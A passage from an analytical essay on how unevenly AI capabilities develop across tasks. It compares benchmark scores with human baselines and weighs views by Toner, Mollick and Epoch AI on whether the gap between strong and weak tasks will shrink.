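OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the same tier in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 21% of these projects and Claude Fable 5.2 on 41.3%.

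*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite end of human difficulty, with 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

These percentages can't be compared as levels of skill. Most people would score nothing on Tier 4, and even strong mathematicians would struggle outside their own field. The lab's human data include one team result for FrontierMath, in which forty outstanding students and experts worked in groups for four and a half hours with internet access and together solved 35% of the problems they received. A score of 10% on the hardest tier could therefore be above the human range for an individual working under similar limits. A score of 86% on easy questions could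 be below the human range, which probably begins close to full marks on those questions.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to showing where AI falls in the human skill range, because it compares AI with a professional on every project. But it uses only one human level, so a failed project gets the same score whether it is slightly worse than the professional's or completely useless.

Other comparisons have similar problems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares human and AI scores on several benchmarks but warns that the scores aren't comparable across benchmarks. For office and household tasks, it sets the human score at 100% because people routinely do such tasks, without measuring how often they succeed. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) adds that human scores often come from small groups or whoever was easy to recruit, which can put the human range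 in the wrong place.

Even so, AI capabilities are uneven across tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI staff had to do for their jobs. None met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. Yet the lab's scale would put one of those two, Fable 5.2, at about the level of a top performer.

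### Will the stagger shrink?

Forecasters disagree about whether this unevenness will last. In *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick describes a picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo that shows AI's ability as a growing, jagged circle. In the picture, human ability stays roughly the same, so the circle eventually covers all of it, even where AI is relatively weak.

There is good evidence for general improvement. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in benchmark scores among leading models, and a statistical test did not support adding a second. But general improvement doesn't reduce the stagger, because if AI gains equally on every task, the distances between tasks stay the same in OOMs and AI reaches the last task just as long after the first.

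For example, AI manages much shorter tasks in computer use than in software. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that the length of task AI can manage has been doubling about twice a year in both. METR's gap between the two, a factor of 40 to 100, is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so computer use is about three years behind and would stay that far behind if both kept growing at the same rate. Similarly, Mertens and colleagues found that newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

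In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that AI may stay uneven for a long time. Like Wei, she expects AI to lag on work that is hard to check. She adds that some work depends on context that can't all be pasted into a model the way code can, including knowledge nobody has written down. For example, a colleague of hers manages research grants at a university, which means using several awkward websites, knowing which instructions are out of date and staying on good terms with the people who can approve an exception.

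Toner also expects AI to lag wherever someone is trying to trick it, as in military work or services open to the public, and wherever the work is partly physical. Event planners, for example, can do most of their job online, but they do it better if they can walk around the venue. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at everything, but she argues that the order in which it surpasses them at different tasks, and the years in between, matter a great deal.

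Mollick also expects unevenness to last, because a small weakness can stop AI from doing a whole job. He describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced 12 systematic reviews of medical research in two days, work that would traditionally take about 12 years of labour. It was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. These limitations caused less than 1% of the errors, yet someone still had to deal with them.

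Developers work on these weaknesses deliberately, which is the strongest reason to expect the stagger to shrink. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Mathematics was one until AI companies concentrated on it. Image generation was another. AI had long been able to do the research and writing for slides, so once image generation improved, it could suddenly make good ones. On this view, a late task can move down the compute scale by several orders of magnitude in a short time.

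Developers don't always work on the weakest task, though. According to the Epoch AI essay, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with a median of about $70,000. Coding is also easier to check than writing. A company that wants revenue therefore has good reason to improve coding, where AI is already strong, and doing so increases the stagger. Morris and colleagues also suspect that training on tasks with checkable answers may make models more jagged, and that more varied training data may make them less so.

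Removing one weakness can also expose another. Epoch AI staff write questions before podcast interviews. If AI wrote these questions, the difficult part would be following up on an unexpected answer during the recording. The essay's author gave three tasks from his job an even chance of automation between late 2027 and early 2029, but expected to keep the job for several years after that because other tasks would replace them. A forecaster who lists only today's obvious weaknesses will underestimate how hard the job is to automate.

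Some people expect AI to fix its own weaknesses once it can do AI research. Morris and colleagues allow for this, although they think unevenness will probably last. Automated research would reduce the stagger if it found methods that help with the late tasks in particular. If it only sped up growth in general, as in Davidson's simulations, it would shorten the delay in years without changing the stagger in OOMs.

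The best starting assumption is that the stagger stays constant in OOMs, since most of the evidence shows tasks improving in parallel. A forecaster can then move individual tasks when developers seem to have made progress on them in particular. Memory deserves the most attention. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories in 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI still seemed to struggle to learn from experience in a complex board game. In November, Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Many late tasks depend on learning on the job, so their positions are not independent. AI could master many of them at almost the same time if developers solve this problem, but otherwise they will all stay late.
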